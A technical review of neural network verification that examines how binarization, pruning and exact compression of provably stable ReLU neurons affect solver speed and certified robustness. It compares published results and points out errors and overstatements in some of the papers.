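Exact verification is especially useful for binarized networks because attacks can badly overestimate their robustness. The step function has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so an attack has to use an approximation. With one common approximation, a large CIFAR-10 network classified 22.8% of the images correctly under attack, but it was actually robust on only 11.1%. Training with a better approximation raised the robust share to 20.1%.

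### Newer solvers and sparser designs

Sparsity also helps MILP solvers on binarized networks. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (*Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, 2024) tested two MNIST networks of the same shape, one with 34% zero weights and the other with 19%. For perturbations of up to half a grey level, the MILP solver averaged 1.2 seconds on the sparser network and 221 seconds on the denser one. On the denser network, it left 28 of 100 images undecided after ten minutes each. Because they tested only one network at each sparsity level, some of the difference may have other causes.

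*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a solver that handles cardinality constraints directly, as MiniSatCS does, but also writes a proof that a separate, formally verified program can check. It solved all 125 robustness queries that had no counterexample, and the checker confirmed 124 within the time limit. The best clause-based method managed 77. Checking the proofs also exposed a bug in the new solver. The solver learns shorter clauses from conflicts than MiniSatCS does, because it records only as many true literals as a contradiction requires, while MiniSatCS records all of them.

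Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, improved the integer program instead. Their method goes through the network layer by layer, finds neurons whose output cannot change and pairs of neurons that cannot take certain outputs together, and adds these facts as constraints. It allows weights of zero but takes the trained network as given, so a user could combine it with sparse training. It verified MNIST networks against larger perturbations than earlier integer programs could handle in the same time.

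Another approach builds the sparsity into the architecture. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which every neuron is a logic gate with exactly two inputs. The connections are random and fixed, and training chooses which of the 16 possible two-input functions each gate computes. Kresse and colleagues checked fairness over all possible inputs, for example whether changing only a person's recorded ethnicity could change a confident prediction. This check requires two copies of the network in one formula. The solver finished within eight hours for every network except the larger ones trained on one credit dataset, but all the networks had only three layers of at most 300 gates and classified small tables of personal data, not images.

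## What pruning does to accuracy and robustness

Pruning can raise the number of images that a verifier proves robust even while it makes the network easier to fool. To judge the cost of pruning, one needs to keep four quantities apart:

- test accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly
- accuracy under attack, the share it still classifies correctly after a particular attack has tried to change the answer
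- true robustness, the share it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation
- provable adversarial accuracy, the share for which a particular verifier proves this within its time limit

On the same set of images, no quantity in this list can be larger than the one before it. True robustness matters most for safety, but usually nobody knows it exactly. An attack gives an upper limit on it and a verifier gives a lower limit. The following numbers are invented to show how the quantities can move in different directions.

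| Out of 1,000 test images (invented) | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 980 | 975 |
| Still correct after an attack | 940 | 900 |
| Truly robust | 900 | 840 |
| Proved robust in time | 500 | 780 |

In this example, pruning reduces the number of robust images by 60, but the verifier proves 280 more images robust. It leaves 60 of the pruned network's robust images undecided, compared with 400 of the original's. An experimenter would not see the third row and could infer from the others only that the original network is robust on 500 to 940 images and the pruned network on 780 to 900. Because these ranges overlap, the experimenter could not tell which network is more robust. The error bounds that Tjeng and colleagues reported for their pruned digit classifier left the same uncertainty.

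### Pruning under adversarial and certified training

In *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) pruned a seven-layer convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. In each round they trained the network, removed 20% of the remaining weights, and reset the others to their initial values. After 16 rounds, about 3% of the weights were left.

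They compared magnitude pruning with two methods that estimate each weight's effect on the loss, and with HYDRA, which learns which weights to keep by minimizing a robust training loss. Two other methods, including the network slimming described earlier, removed whole channels. They trained some networks adversarially with a fast one-step attack and others with certified training.

The verifier was β-CROWN, an exact branch-and-bound method that runs on GPUs. It had a limit of 300 seconds for each of 200 test images. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

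| Training and pruning | Kept | Test accuracy | Under attack | Proved robust | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, unpruned | All | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% | 279 s |
| Adversarial, magnitude | 3% of weights | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% | 135 s |
| Adversarial, slimming | 35% of channels | 56.9% | 49.6% | 26.0% | 73 s |
| Certified, unpruned | All | 54.1% | – | 43.0% | 6.7 s |
| Certified, magnitude | 13% of weights | 61.0% | – | 50.1% | 6.7 s |
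| Certified, slimming | 79% of channels | 59.2% | – | 47.5% | 5.7 s |

With adversarial training, pruning raised provable accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 12.5 to 24.5 percentage points, depending on the method, and by up to 40 points on Fashion-MNIST. But test accuracy and accuracy under attack both fell. The unpruned CIFAR-10 network's true robustness is between about 1.5% and 68.6%, and the magnitude-pruned network's is between about 23.5% and 55.4%. Pruning may therefore have made the network less robust while making it much easier to verify.

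The results for certified training are easier to interpret because provable accuracy was almost the same as true robustness. The verifier took 6.7 seconds per image on average, so at most about 2% of the images could have reached the 300-second limit. The unpruned network could hardly have been robust on more than 45% of the images, and the verifier proved the magnitude-pruned network robust on 50.1%, so pruning did make the network more robust on the images tested.

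Most of this gain came from classifying more images correctly. The share of correctly classified images that were proved robust rose only from about 79% to 82%. Longer training does not explain the extra accuracy, because every round restarted from the initial weights. A plausible explanation is that sparse weights tighten the bounds. Certified training penalizes loose bounds as well as real weaknesses, so tighter bounds could reduce the accuracy lost in making the network provably robust.

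Li and colleagues reported the best sparsity level for each method, chosen on the same 200 images, which exaggerates the gains somewhat. But magnitude pruning beat the unpruned network at almost every level they tried. They averaged the certified results over five training runs, while each adversarial result comes from a single run. The benefit nearly disappeared at ε = 8/255, where magnitude pruning raised provable accuracy only from 29.3% to 29.8% and test accuracy fell by about one point.

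### Stable neurons and lost flexibility

Li and colleagues say the gains come from tighter bounds and fewer unstable neurons. In their adversarially trained networks, the share of unstable neurons generally fell as sparsity rose. They point out that this makes a network less flexible, because a network in which every neuron is stable computes a linear function. That may be harmless around a single image, but a network that is nearly linear over a wide range of inputs cannot separate complicated classes. They attribute the 20-point drop in test accuracy under adversarial training to this loss of flexibility.

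Their own method tries to stabilize the neurons that matter least. If a neuron's pre-activation lies between l and u, they add to the training loss

−tanh(1 + l·u/γ²),

where γ is the neuron's batch normalization scale. For an unstable neuron, l·u is negative, which raises the penalty. Dividing by γ² makes the penalty largest for neurons with small scales. For example, with l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, the penalty is 0 if γ = 0.5 and about −0.73 if γ = 2, so training pushes harder on the first neuron.

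Xiao and colleagues' earlier stability term lacks this division. With certified training and magnitude pruning on CIFAR-10, the new term gave 51.2% provable accuracy, the earlier one 46.3%, and magnitude pruning alone 50.1%. The tables show that the resulting gain of 8.2 points over the unpruned network came from certified training, not from "standard training" as the abstract states.

Li and colleagues also found that resetting the remaining weights after each round worked better than fine-tuning them. With fine-tuning, provable accuracy tended to collapse in the third round. Many of the verification experiments described earlier used fine-tuning, so they may have understated what pruning can achieve, at least with certified training.

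### How much to prune

In *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, Le and Cao (2026) kept test accuracy nearly constant and varied only the pruning ratio. They trained ten small residual networks (ResNet4) on MNIST and ten on a NASA dataset for recognizing frost in images of the Martian surface. They pruned the smallest weights in the convolutional layers, at ratios from 10% to 80%, and retrained each network until it reached 99.4% accuracy on MNIST or 84% on the frost images.

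The table gives the average number of inputs, out of 100 per network, that α,β-CROWN proved robust within five minutes each.

| Weights pruned | MNIST, ε = 0.006 | MNIST, ε = 0.008 | Frost, ε = 0.0003 | Frost, ε = 0.0006 | Frost, ε = 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 22.3 | 77.3 | 62.1 | 39.1 |
| 20% | 75.0 | 11.8 | 77.6 | 62.9 | 36.5 |
| 40% | 84.4 | 25.1 | 79.8 | 63.3 | 35.6 |
| 50% | 84.5 | 19.7 | 78.5 | 62.2 | 33.9 |
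| 70% | 65.9 | 10.8 | 82.1 | 65.3 | 39.1 |
| 80% | 51.2 | 2.1 | 81.4 | 63.8 | 37.9 |

The MNIST results peak at 40–50% pruning. The frost results peak at 60–80% for most perturbation sizes, but at the two largest sizes the unpruned networks match or slightly beat all the pruned ones. The abstract gives the best range for frost as 70–90%, although the experiments stopped at 80%.

The peaks are less certain than they appear in the table, because networks trained in the same way differed widely. At ε = 0.006, the unpruned MNIST networks had a standard deviation of 22 inputs. If we treat the groups as independent, the advantage of 40% pruning is about 3 inputs, with a standard error of about 8. The MNIST results also get worse at 10% and 20% pruning before they improve, which looks more like noise than a real pattern. For frost at ε = 0.0003, the advantage of 70% pruning is 4.8 inputs, with a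 standard error of 2. This is more convincing, but 70% was the best of eight ratios.

The fall of 30 inputs on MNIST at 80% pruning is much clearer, at more than three times its standard error. These networks had lost almost no test accuracy, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

Le and Cao do not report accuracy under attack, or how many of the unproved inputs had counterexamples and how many timed out. The heavily pruned MNIST networks may therefore have been less robust, or only harder to verify. A longer time limit would help only in the second case.

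### Choosing the weights by optimization

Magnitude pruning looks only at the size of each weight. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, instead choose new weights for a trained network by solving a linear program for each layer, starting with the first. They would like to minimize the number of non-zero weights and biases. Because that problem is hard, they minimize the sum of the absolute values, Σ|w| + Σ|b|, as L1 regularization does. For every image in a validation set, the new weights must meet three conditions:

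- each neuron's output in the layer changes by at most a tolerance t
- each ReLU in this layer and the later ones stays in the same on or off state
- the network still gives the image its correct class

Fixing the ReLU states makes the problem linear. Once the solver has found a layer's new weights, they stay fixed while it works on the next layer.

Even with t = 0, the method can remove many weights. A first-layer neuron in a digit classifier has 784 weights and a bias, and the 200 validation images impose only 200 conditions on them. A linear program like this always has an optimal solution with no more non-zero values than conditions, so at most 200 of the 785 values need to remain. Later layers have fewer inputs per neuron, which leaves less room to remove weights.

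The conditions apply only to the validation images themselves, not to perturbed versions of them or any other inputs, despite the phrase "hard robustness guarantees" in the paper's title. A limit that held throughout the perturbation region would be much more useful. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) shows that if pruning changes each class score by at most τ anywhere in the region, and the correct class always wins by more than 2τ in the pruned network, then the original network is robust too. This is because pruning can widen the gap between the correct class and a rival by at most 2τ. But finding a valid τ requires bounding the difference between the two networks over the whole region, which can itself be a difficult verification problem.

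### More proofs, and more robustness

Baninajjar and colleagues tested the method on fully connected digit classifiers with two incomplete verifiers, ERAN and their own SafeDeep. For a network with two layers of 50 neurons at ε = 0.03, the share of 200 test images that SafeDeep proved robust rose from 41% to 79.5%. For eight layers of 200 neurons at ε = 0.02, the share rose from 5.5% to 69%, and the average time fell from 325 to 140 seconds. The largest improvement they report is 76-fold, where the number of images ERAN proved robust rose from one to 76.

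Tighter bounds could explain these figures, so the researchers also ran the exact verifier Marabou on the smallest network. They ran 1,800 queries, one for each of nine rival classes on each of 200 images, with a limit of 600 seconds per query.

| | Sparse network robust | Sparse network not robust | Sparse network timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original robust | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Original not robust | 269 | 275 | 261 |
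| Original timed out | 927 | 0 | 27 |

The sparse network is robust on at least 1,237 questions, while the original is robust on at most 995, even counting all 954 of its timeouts as robust. The optimization therefore made this network more robust as well as easier to verify. The original was trained in the ordinary way, which left plenty of room for improvement. For larger networks, more than 75% of the questions timed out, so there is no similar evidence for them.

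In the same paper, the magnitude-pruned networks had about the same accuracy as the optimized ones, but the incomplete verifiers proved far fewer images robust. Baninajjar and colleagues also tested a published set of classifiers with seven layers of 200 neurons, pruned by magnitude at rates from 10% to 90%. None was easier to verify than the unpruned network.

Exact verifiers got large speedups from magnitude pruning partly because their linear programs became smaller, so those speedups need not contradict this result. An incomplete verifier proves more only if its bounds become tighter, and the smallest weights widen the bounds least. If the absolute values of the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, zeroing the smallest half reduces their sum by only a quarter, whereas the optimization reduces that sum directly.

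This does not fully explain the result at 90%, because removing the smallest 90% of such weights would reduce the sum by 81%. Later training may have enlarged the remaining weights, but Baninajjar and colleagues do not examine this.

The optimized networks sometimes lost accuracy too. For 23 networks that detect epileptic seizures, one per patient, average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5%. Magnitude pruning gave 84.1% when it removed 40–50% of the weights, but only 68.4% at the same sparsity as the optimized networks. Baninajjar and colleagues do not mention fine-tuning after magnitude pruning, which would probably have recovered some of this loss. For 14 networks that detect irregular heartbeats, optimization raised accuracy from 91.5% to 92.0%.

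A larger tolerance gives sparser networks but can reduce accuracy more. In a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, accuracy was above 90% when the tolerance for change in each neuron's output was 10% or less, but about 80% when it was 30%. Baninajjar and colleagues attribute the drop to the small validation set, since 200 images only loosely constrain such a large network.

### Pruning too far

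In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) repeatedly zeroed a third of the remaining weights in image classifiers, retrained them, and measured how well they withstood attacks. Robustness rose at moderate sparsity and fell sharply at higher sparsity. The fall sometimes began before test accuracy dropped, particularly for attacks that minimize the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images.

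They also attacked two very sparse digit classifiers from earlier work on compression. One attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by the same small amount. The other, DeepFool, searches for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, that makes the network misclassify an image, so a larger distance means a more robust network.

| Network | Weights zeroed | Accuracy under the sign attack | Average DeepFool distance |
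|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| Fully connected | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| Convolutional | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| Convolutional | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The sparse fully connected network resisted one attack better than the dense network did but was more vulnerable to the other, so testing with a single attack can be misleading. The sparse convolutional network did worse than its dense counterpart against both. The attacks are old and fairly weak, and a stronger one could change the comparison.

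Guo and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why moderate pruning might help. If L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the predicted class's score and a rival's can change near an image, then no change to the image smaller than

(current gap) / L

can make the rival win. They show that an upper limit on the expected value of L falls as more weights are randomly set to zero. But pruning can also shrink the gap in the numerator, and a lower upper limit does not mean that L itself is lower.

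In a later paper, *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) use a similar argument to make a stronger claim. They study networks that control simulated robots while an adversary distorts what the robots observe, and prove that zeroing weights never increases a certain upper limit on the harm the adversary can do. They conclude in the abstract that "pruning never makes the policy less robust", but this does not follow, because the actual harm can increase while staying below the limit.

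For example, suppose a network has two neurons that both compute max(0, x), and its output subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero, whatever x is. Their limit uses the product of the layers' weight norms, which is 2 for this network. Setting one of the output weights to zero lowers the product to about 1.41, but the output now changes with x whenever x is positive.

The experiments do not support the claim either. On a walking task, robustness rose at first, then collapsed once Pedley and colleagues had pruned more than half of the weights. On a hopping-robot task, it improved until they had pruned about 40%. Both results fit Guo and colleagues' finding that moderate pruning can improve robustness but heavy pruning can reduce it, though the turning point varies widely between networks.

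### Losses concentrated in some classes

Average accuracy can also hide which images a network gets wrong after pruning. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each of several pruning rates on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested whether accuracy on each class changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy.

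| Weights pruned | Overall accuracy | Classes significantly affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

A test at the 5% level would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, so the 68 classes flagged at 30% pruning are weak evidence of an effect. The counts at higher pruning rates are far above the number expected by chance. Some of the affected classes did better than average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, pruning significantly affected one class at 50% and two at 90%.

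The images most affected by pruning were often already difficult to classify. At 90% pruning, the most common answer among the pruned networks differed from the most common answer among the unpruned networks for about 10% of the ImageNet test images. The unpruned networks classified only about 40% of these images correctly. Many of the images showed several objects, had a doubtful label, or required distinguishing between similar classes, such as two kinds of crab.

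Pruned networks were also more sensitive to ordinary image damage. At 90% pruning, their accuracy was 40% lower than that of unpruned networks on the same images with a kind of random noise common in low light, and about 8% lower on images with altered brightness. Hooker and colleagues did not test adversarial perturbations of limited size, so these results do not show how many images a verifier could prove robust. However, they suggest that provable accuracy should be checked for each class. Li and colleagues, Le and Cao, and Baninajjar and colleagues report only an average over all classes, which could conceal a class that the network no longer handles reliably.

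### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how the networks were trained. Li and colleagues pruned the same architecture on the same images with both kinds of training, and test accuracy fell with one and rose with the other. The training is the most likely reason, although the best pruning rates also differed.

The choice of verifier can matter almost as much as pruning. Li and colleagues' magnitude-pruned CIFAR-10 networks with certified training scored 43.6% with the incomplete verifier CROWN, 47.2% with interval arithmetic and 50.1% with β-CROWN. That 6.5-point spread is nearly as large as the 7.1 points they gained by pruning. Making the verification problem smaller can also worsen results with some verifiers. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) removes stably active neurons from the problem given to a verifier based on semidefinite programming,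 a kind of convex optimization. This saved time but loosened some constraints, and one version of the verifier certified fewer images.

Studies of neuron and channel pruning conflict more directly. *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (Jordao and Pedrini, 2021) found that removing filters or whole layers made convolutional networks more robust to attacks, even with ordinary training. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues found that training a network so that a few neurons have most of the total weight magnitude made it less robust, even with adversarial training. When they fine-tuned networks after pruning, robustness fell much faster than test accuracy.

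Barsbey and colleagues attribute the harm to weight being concentrated in fewer neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, each with two weights of 1. Changing each input by ε can move either neuron's pre-activation by at most 2ε. If training instead puts all the weight into one neuron and keeps the sum of squares the same, that neuron has two weights of about 1.41, and the same change can move its pre-activation by about 2.83ε. An attacker can exploit this greater sensitivity.

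In several experiments, Barsbey and colleagues kept the overall size of the weights fixed to isolate this effect. The penalties used to help verifiers usually shrink the weights as well, which has the opposite effect. When Barsbey and colleagues used an ordinary penalty that did both, the two effects competed, and robustness eventually fell as the penalty grew stronger. This may explain part of the conflict with Jordao and Pedrini, who pruned networks differently, but neither study tests this explanation.

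It is also unclear which weights a pruned network should start from when retrained. Li and colleagues got better results by returning to the initial weights than by fine-tuning. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020) reports that a pruned network was more robust if it inherited the weights of a large robust network than if it started from random ones. These findings are compatible because Li and colleagues reused the original starting weights instead of drawing new random ones, but no experiment here compares all three options.

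Le and Cao found that frost networks tolerated 80% pruning and MNIST networks did not. This difference is unexplained, and they leave the question to future work. The tasks differ in the number of classes, the accuracy required and the size of the perturbations. Le and Cao also stopped training at a fixed accuracy, so networks at different pruning ratios may have trained for different lengths of time.

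## Removing provably stable neurons without changing the output

A proof about a pruned network does not normally apply to the original, but some neurons can be removed without changing any output. A ReLU neuron that is off for every possible input contributes nothing to the next layer. One that is on for every input only computes a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, which the remaining neurons can sometimes compute instead.

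### Equivalence over a domain

Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, call two networks locally equivalent over a domain D if they give the same output for every input in D:

f₁(x) = f₂(x) for all x in D.

For digit images, D is [0, 1]^784, because each of the 784 pixels has a value from 0 to 1. The networks may differ outside D, but no valid image lies there.

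Removing stable neurons would be almost useless without a limit on the inputs. For example, a neuron with the pre-activation x1 + x2 + 1 is on everywhere in [0, 1]², but it is off at (−1, −1). If inputs could take any real value, every first-layer neuron with a non-zero weight would be on for some inputs and off for others, so none of these neurons would be stable.

Replacing a network with a smaller one that is locally equivalent is exact compression. The smaller network needs no fine-tuning and has the same accuracy, robustness to any legal perturbation, and weak classes as the original. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021), by the same three researchers and Xin Yu, uses the word "exact" rather than "lossless" because some researchers also use "lossless" for compression that only preserves average accuracy.

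### Deleting, merging and folding

Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam's algorithm, LEO (Lossless Expressiveness Optimization), goes through the layers in order and looks for three opportunities.

A stably inactive neuron is the simplest kind to remove. Its output h is zero throughout D, so it adds zero to every neuron it feeds. LEO deletes it and its weights without having to change anything else in the network.

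A stably active neuron is harder to remove because its output varies. LEO can merge it into other stably active neurons if its incoming weights are a linear combination of theirs. Suppose neuron i has weights wᵢ = Σ αₖwₖ, where the sum runs over other stably active neurons in the layer. All of these neurons are always on, so hₖ = wₖ·x + bₖ, where x is the previous layer's output. Therefore wₖ·x = hₖ − bₖ, and

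hᵢ = Σ αₖ(hₖ − bₖ) + bᵢ = Σ αₖhₖ + (bᵢ − Σ αₖbₖ).

If a neuron in the next layer gives hᵢ the weight v, LEO adds v·αₖ to that neuron's weight for each hₖ and v·(bᵢ − Σ αₖbₖ) to its bias, which makes neuron i redundant.

For example, let the domain be [0, 1]² and let

- h1 = x1 + x2 + 1
- h2 = 2x1 + 2x2 + 3
- y = 3h1 + h2

Both neurons are stably active, since h1 ranges from 1 to 3 and h2 from 3 to 7. The weights of h2 are twice those of h1, so α = 2, and the bias correction is 3 − 2·1 = 1. This gives h2 = 2h1 + 1, and therefore y = 5h1 + 1. At the input (1, 1), the original network computes 3·3 + 7 = 16 and the merged one computes 5·3 + 1 = 16.

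The proof in Serra and colleagues' paper subtracts Σ αₖbₖ, as here, but the pseudocode for LEO adds it. Following the pseudocode in this example would give y = 5h1 + 5, which is 4 too large for every input. The error cannot have affected the published results, because LEO never found a merge in the experiments. The pseudocode for the 2021 version has the correct sign.

If every neuron left in a layer is stably active, the whole layer is linear and LEO can fold it away. Suppose the layer computes Wx + b and the next layer applies weights V and biases c. Then

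V(Wx + b) + c = (VW)x + (Vb + c),

so the next layer can take its input directly from the layer before, with weights VW and biases Vb + c. In the example, folding gives y = 5x1 + 5x2 + 6 and leaves no hidden neurons.

Folding always removes neurons, but it can add weights. For example, a layer of 10 neurons between two layers of 400 has 8,000 incoming and outgoing weights, while connecting the outer layers directly takes 160,000. Serra and colleagues did not expect to fold layers of trained networks in practice, except over a very small domain.

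### The cost of proving stability

To show that a neuron is stable, LEO computes the maximum and minimum of its pre-activation over D. In the first layer, interval arithmetic gives both exactly. With inputs between 0 and 1, the maximum is the bias plus all the positive weights, and the minimum is the bias plus all the negative weights. In later layers, interval bounds are too loose, so LEO finds each value by solving a separate MILP that contains the exact ReLU constraints for all earlier layers.

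The solver can stop before finding the exact maximum if it proves an upper bound below zero, which shows that the neuron is stably inactive, or finds an input that turns the neuron on, which shows that it isn't. Serra and colleagues stopped each search at that point, but LEO still took about 28 seconds for networks with two layers of 25 neurons, 103 to 112 seconds for two layers of 50, and 385 to 456 seconds for two layers of 100. Each doubling of the width roughly quadrupled the runtime.

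Zhong, Wang and Khoo prove in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) that deciding whether a neuron is stable is NP-hard. They attach an extra ReLU to a network's output. Deciding whether this ReLU is always on amounts to deciding whether the output can ever fall below zero, which is an NP-complete verification problem.

Exact compression therefore requires solving verification problems to make verification easier. These problems cover the whole domain instead of a small region around one image, so more of the neurons in earlier layers are unstable. One of these MILPs may well be harder than a typical robustness query on the same network.

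### One search for unseen states

The 2021 paper replaces the separate MILPs with a single one, in an algorithm called ISA (Identifying Stable Activations). ISA takes advantage of instability being easy to prove. One input that turns a neuron on and another that turns it off are enough, and each input provides evidence about every neuron in the network at once.

ISA first runs the training images through the network and makes two lists. List P contains the neurons that no image has turned on, and list Q contains those that no image has turned off. The solver then looks for a valid input that puts as many of these neurons as possible into a state not yet seen. With zᵢ = 1 when neuron i is on, the problem is to maximize

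Σ pᵢ + Σ qᵢ

where the first sum runs over P and the second over Q, subject to

- pᵢ ≤ zᵢ for each neuron in P
- qᵢ ≤ 1 − zᵢ for each neuron in Q
- the usual ReLU constraints for the whole network

Each pᵢ can be 1 only if the input turns neuron i on, and each qᵢ can be 1 only if the input turns neuron i off. The maximum is therefore the largest number of neurons that a single input can put in a new state. ISA removes these neurons from their lists and continues.

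When the maximum is zero, every neuron still on a list is stable. If some valid input turned on a neuron in P, the solver could set that neuron's pᵢ to 1, and the maximum would be at least 1. So no valid input turns on any neuron in P, and by the same reasoning none turns off any neuron in Q.

A network with one input x between 0 and 1 illustrates the procedure. Its three neurons have the pre-activations x − 0.9, x − 1.2 and x + 0.5. The training inputs all lie between 0 and 0.8, so the first two neurons are off and the third is on for every one of them. The solver finds x = 1, which turns on the first neuron, so ISA removes that neuron from list P. The next maximum is zero, which proves that the second neuron is stably inactive and the third is stably active. Relying on the training data alone would have led to wrongly deleting the first neuron.

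For a network with N neurons, ISA needs at most N + 1 of these maximizations, even without training images. The first input shows one state of every neuron, which leaves N states unseen, and each later solution with a positive value reveals at least one of them. In practice, ISA calls the solver only once. Whenever the solver finds a solution, a routine sets the variables for the newly seen states to zero, and the search continues.

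Any input gives a valid solution, because running it through the network determines which neurons are on. ISA takes its inputs from the relaxed linear programs that the solver solves along the way. These programs are only an approximate guide, but they tend to lead to inputs that produce unseen neuron states.

ISA's median speedup over LEO was 83 times on MNIST, 183 times on CIFAR-10 and 137 times on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The speedup grew with network size. On MNIST it was 77 times for two layers of 100 neurons and 193 times for two layers of 400. The initial pass over the training images alone made ISA about three times faster on the smallest of these networks.

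The guarantee still depends on the solver's numerical accuracy. If a rounding error made the solver miss the only input that activates a neuron, ISA would delete that neuron even though it can affect the output. Rounding errors have similarly led exact verifiers to accept false robustness claims.

### How many neurons can go

Serra and colleagues trained 31 digit classifiers for each combination of width and L1 penalty. The table gives average numbers of neurons across both hidden layers.

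| Neurons per layer | L1 constant | Test accuracy | Stably inactive | Stably active | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 96.68% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 25 | 0.0002 | 97.24% | 4 | 1 | 45 |
| 25 | 0.001 | 95.76% | 11 | 10 | 29 |
| 100 | 0 | 98.00% | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 98.14% | 30 | 29 | 141 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 97.14% | 62 | 93 | 45 |

Without the L1 penalty, no neuron was stable in any of these networks. This is unsurprising because the input domain includes every possible pattern of grey pixels. If half of a first-layer neuron's 784 weights are +0.02 and half are −0.02, the positive weights add up to 7.84, and the neuron is stably inactive only if its bias is −7.84 or lower. If the penalty has shrunk those weights to ±0.00001, the positive ones add up to about 0.004, and a bias of −0.01 is enough. Serra and colleagues found that the penalty made each neuron's weights orders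 of magnitude smaller than its bias.

The weaker penalty slightly improved accuracy and still made some neurons removable. The stronger penalty made far more neurons stable but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

Serra, Yu and colleagues then used ISA on larger networks, testing 21 combinations of dataset and architecture with five training runs for each setting. In 14 of the combinations, at least one penalty made the network both more accurate and smaller after compression. The table shows some of the best results with little or no loss of accuracy.

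| Dataset and hidden layers | Accuracy without L1 | Accuracy with L1 | Neurons removed | Connections removed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 of 100 | 97.92% | 97.91% | 18% | 31% | 3.5 s |
| MNIST, 2 of 800 | 98.21% | 98.23% | 12% | 22% | 1,300 s |
| MNIST, 5 of 100 | 98.06% | 98.1% | 18% | 32% | 3,000 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2 of 100 | 54.3% | 53.6% | 31% | 56% | 13 s |
| CIFAR-10, 3 of 100 | 53.7% | 53.8% | 22% | 32% | 13 s |
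| CIFAR-100, 2 of 200 | 28.2% | 28.1% | 31% | 42% | 27 s |

The paper's summary puts the removable share on MNIST at around 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections for networks as accurate as those trained without a penalty. These figures are slightly higher than those in its tables, where networks of equal accuracy lose about 18% of their neurons and 32% of their connections. The share of connections removed reaches 40% only where accuracy has dropped by about 0.3 points.

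On CIFAR-10, the networks that had 56% of their connections removed were 0.7 percentage points less accurate than those trained without the penalty, although the abstract says accuracy was no worse. The loss is probably real but small, since each figure comes from five runs with a spread of half a point or less. The largest reduction with no loss of accuracy was 32%.

The times vary a lot. One of the five networks with five layers of 100 ran past the three-hour limit and is excluded from the average in the table. For two layers of 800 on MNIST, ISA took 38 seconds without a penalty, 1,300 seconds with a penalty of 0.000075 and 90 seconds with 0.00015. A likely explanation is that without a penalty, the training images show both states of nearly every neuron, so there is little left to prove. A moderate penalty leaves many neurons that hardly ever switch, and the solver has to rule out the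 rare inputs that might switch them. A stronger penalty narrows the neurons' ranges enough to make those proofs easy.

ISA could remove 89% to 95% of the neurons from autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) trained with the strongest penalty, and in most runs every hidden layer was completely stable. The output layer also used ReLUs, and in a few cases these were all stable too, so the whole network was a linear function over the domain. But the strongest penalty also raised the error to between 1.7 and 2.6 times that of the unpenalized network, so the network had lost much of its ability to reproduce its input before any compression.

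### Merging without linear dependence

All the compression in LEO's experiments came from stably inactive neurons. With 100 neurons per layer and the stronger penalty, LEO deleted 62 neurons but kept all 93 that were stably active. Training produces noisy, real-valued weights, so one neuron's weights are very unlikely to be an exact combination of other neurons' weights unless the layer has more stably active neurons than inputs. In this network, the first layer had 784 inputs and the second layer still had about 63 inputs.

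Zhong and colleagues found a way to merge stably active neurons with independent weights. Each neuron in the next layer receives one linear function of these neurons' inputs from the group. One new neuron can compute that function, so a group of any size can shrink to as many neurons as the next layer has.

Suppose the second neuron in the earlier example is h2 = 2x1 + x2 + 3, so its weights are no longer a multiple of h1's. The output is now y = 3h1 + h2 = 5x1 + 4x2 + 6. A single neuron can compute this sum, and it is stably active because the sum is never below 6. If the sum could be negative, we could keep the new neuron active by adding a constant to its bias and subtracting the same constant in the next layer.

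Working backwards from the output removes more neurons, because each layer has already shrunk by the time the method reaches the one before it. In LEO's most heavily penalized networks, the second layer has about 58 stably active neurons that feed ten class scores, so ten neurons could replace them. That would leave about 27 neurons in the second layer, so 27 could replace the 36 stably active neurons in the first. By this arithmetic, the network would shrink from 200 neurons to about 82, compared with 138 after LEO.

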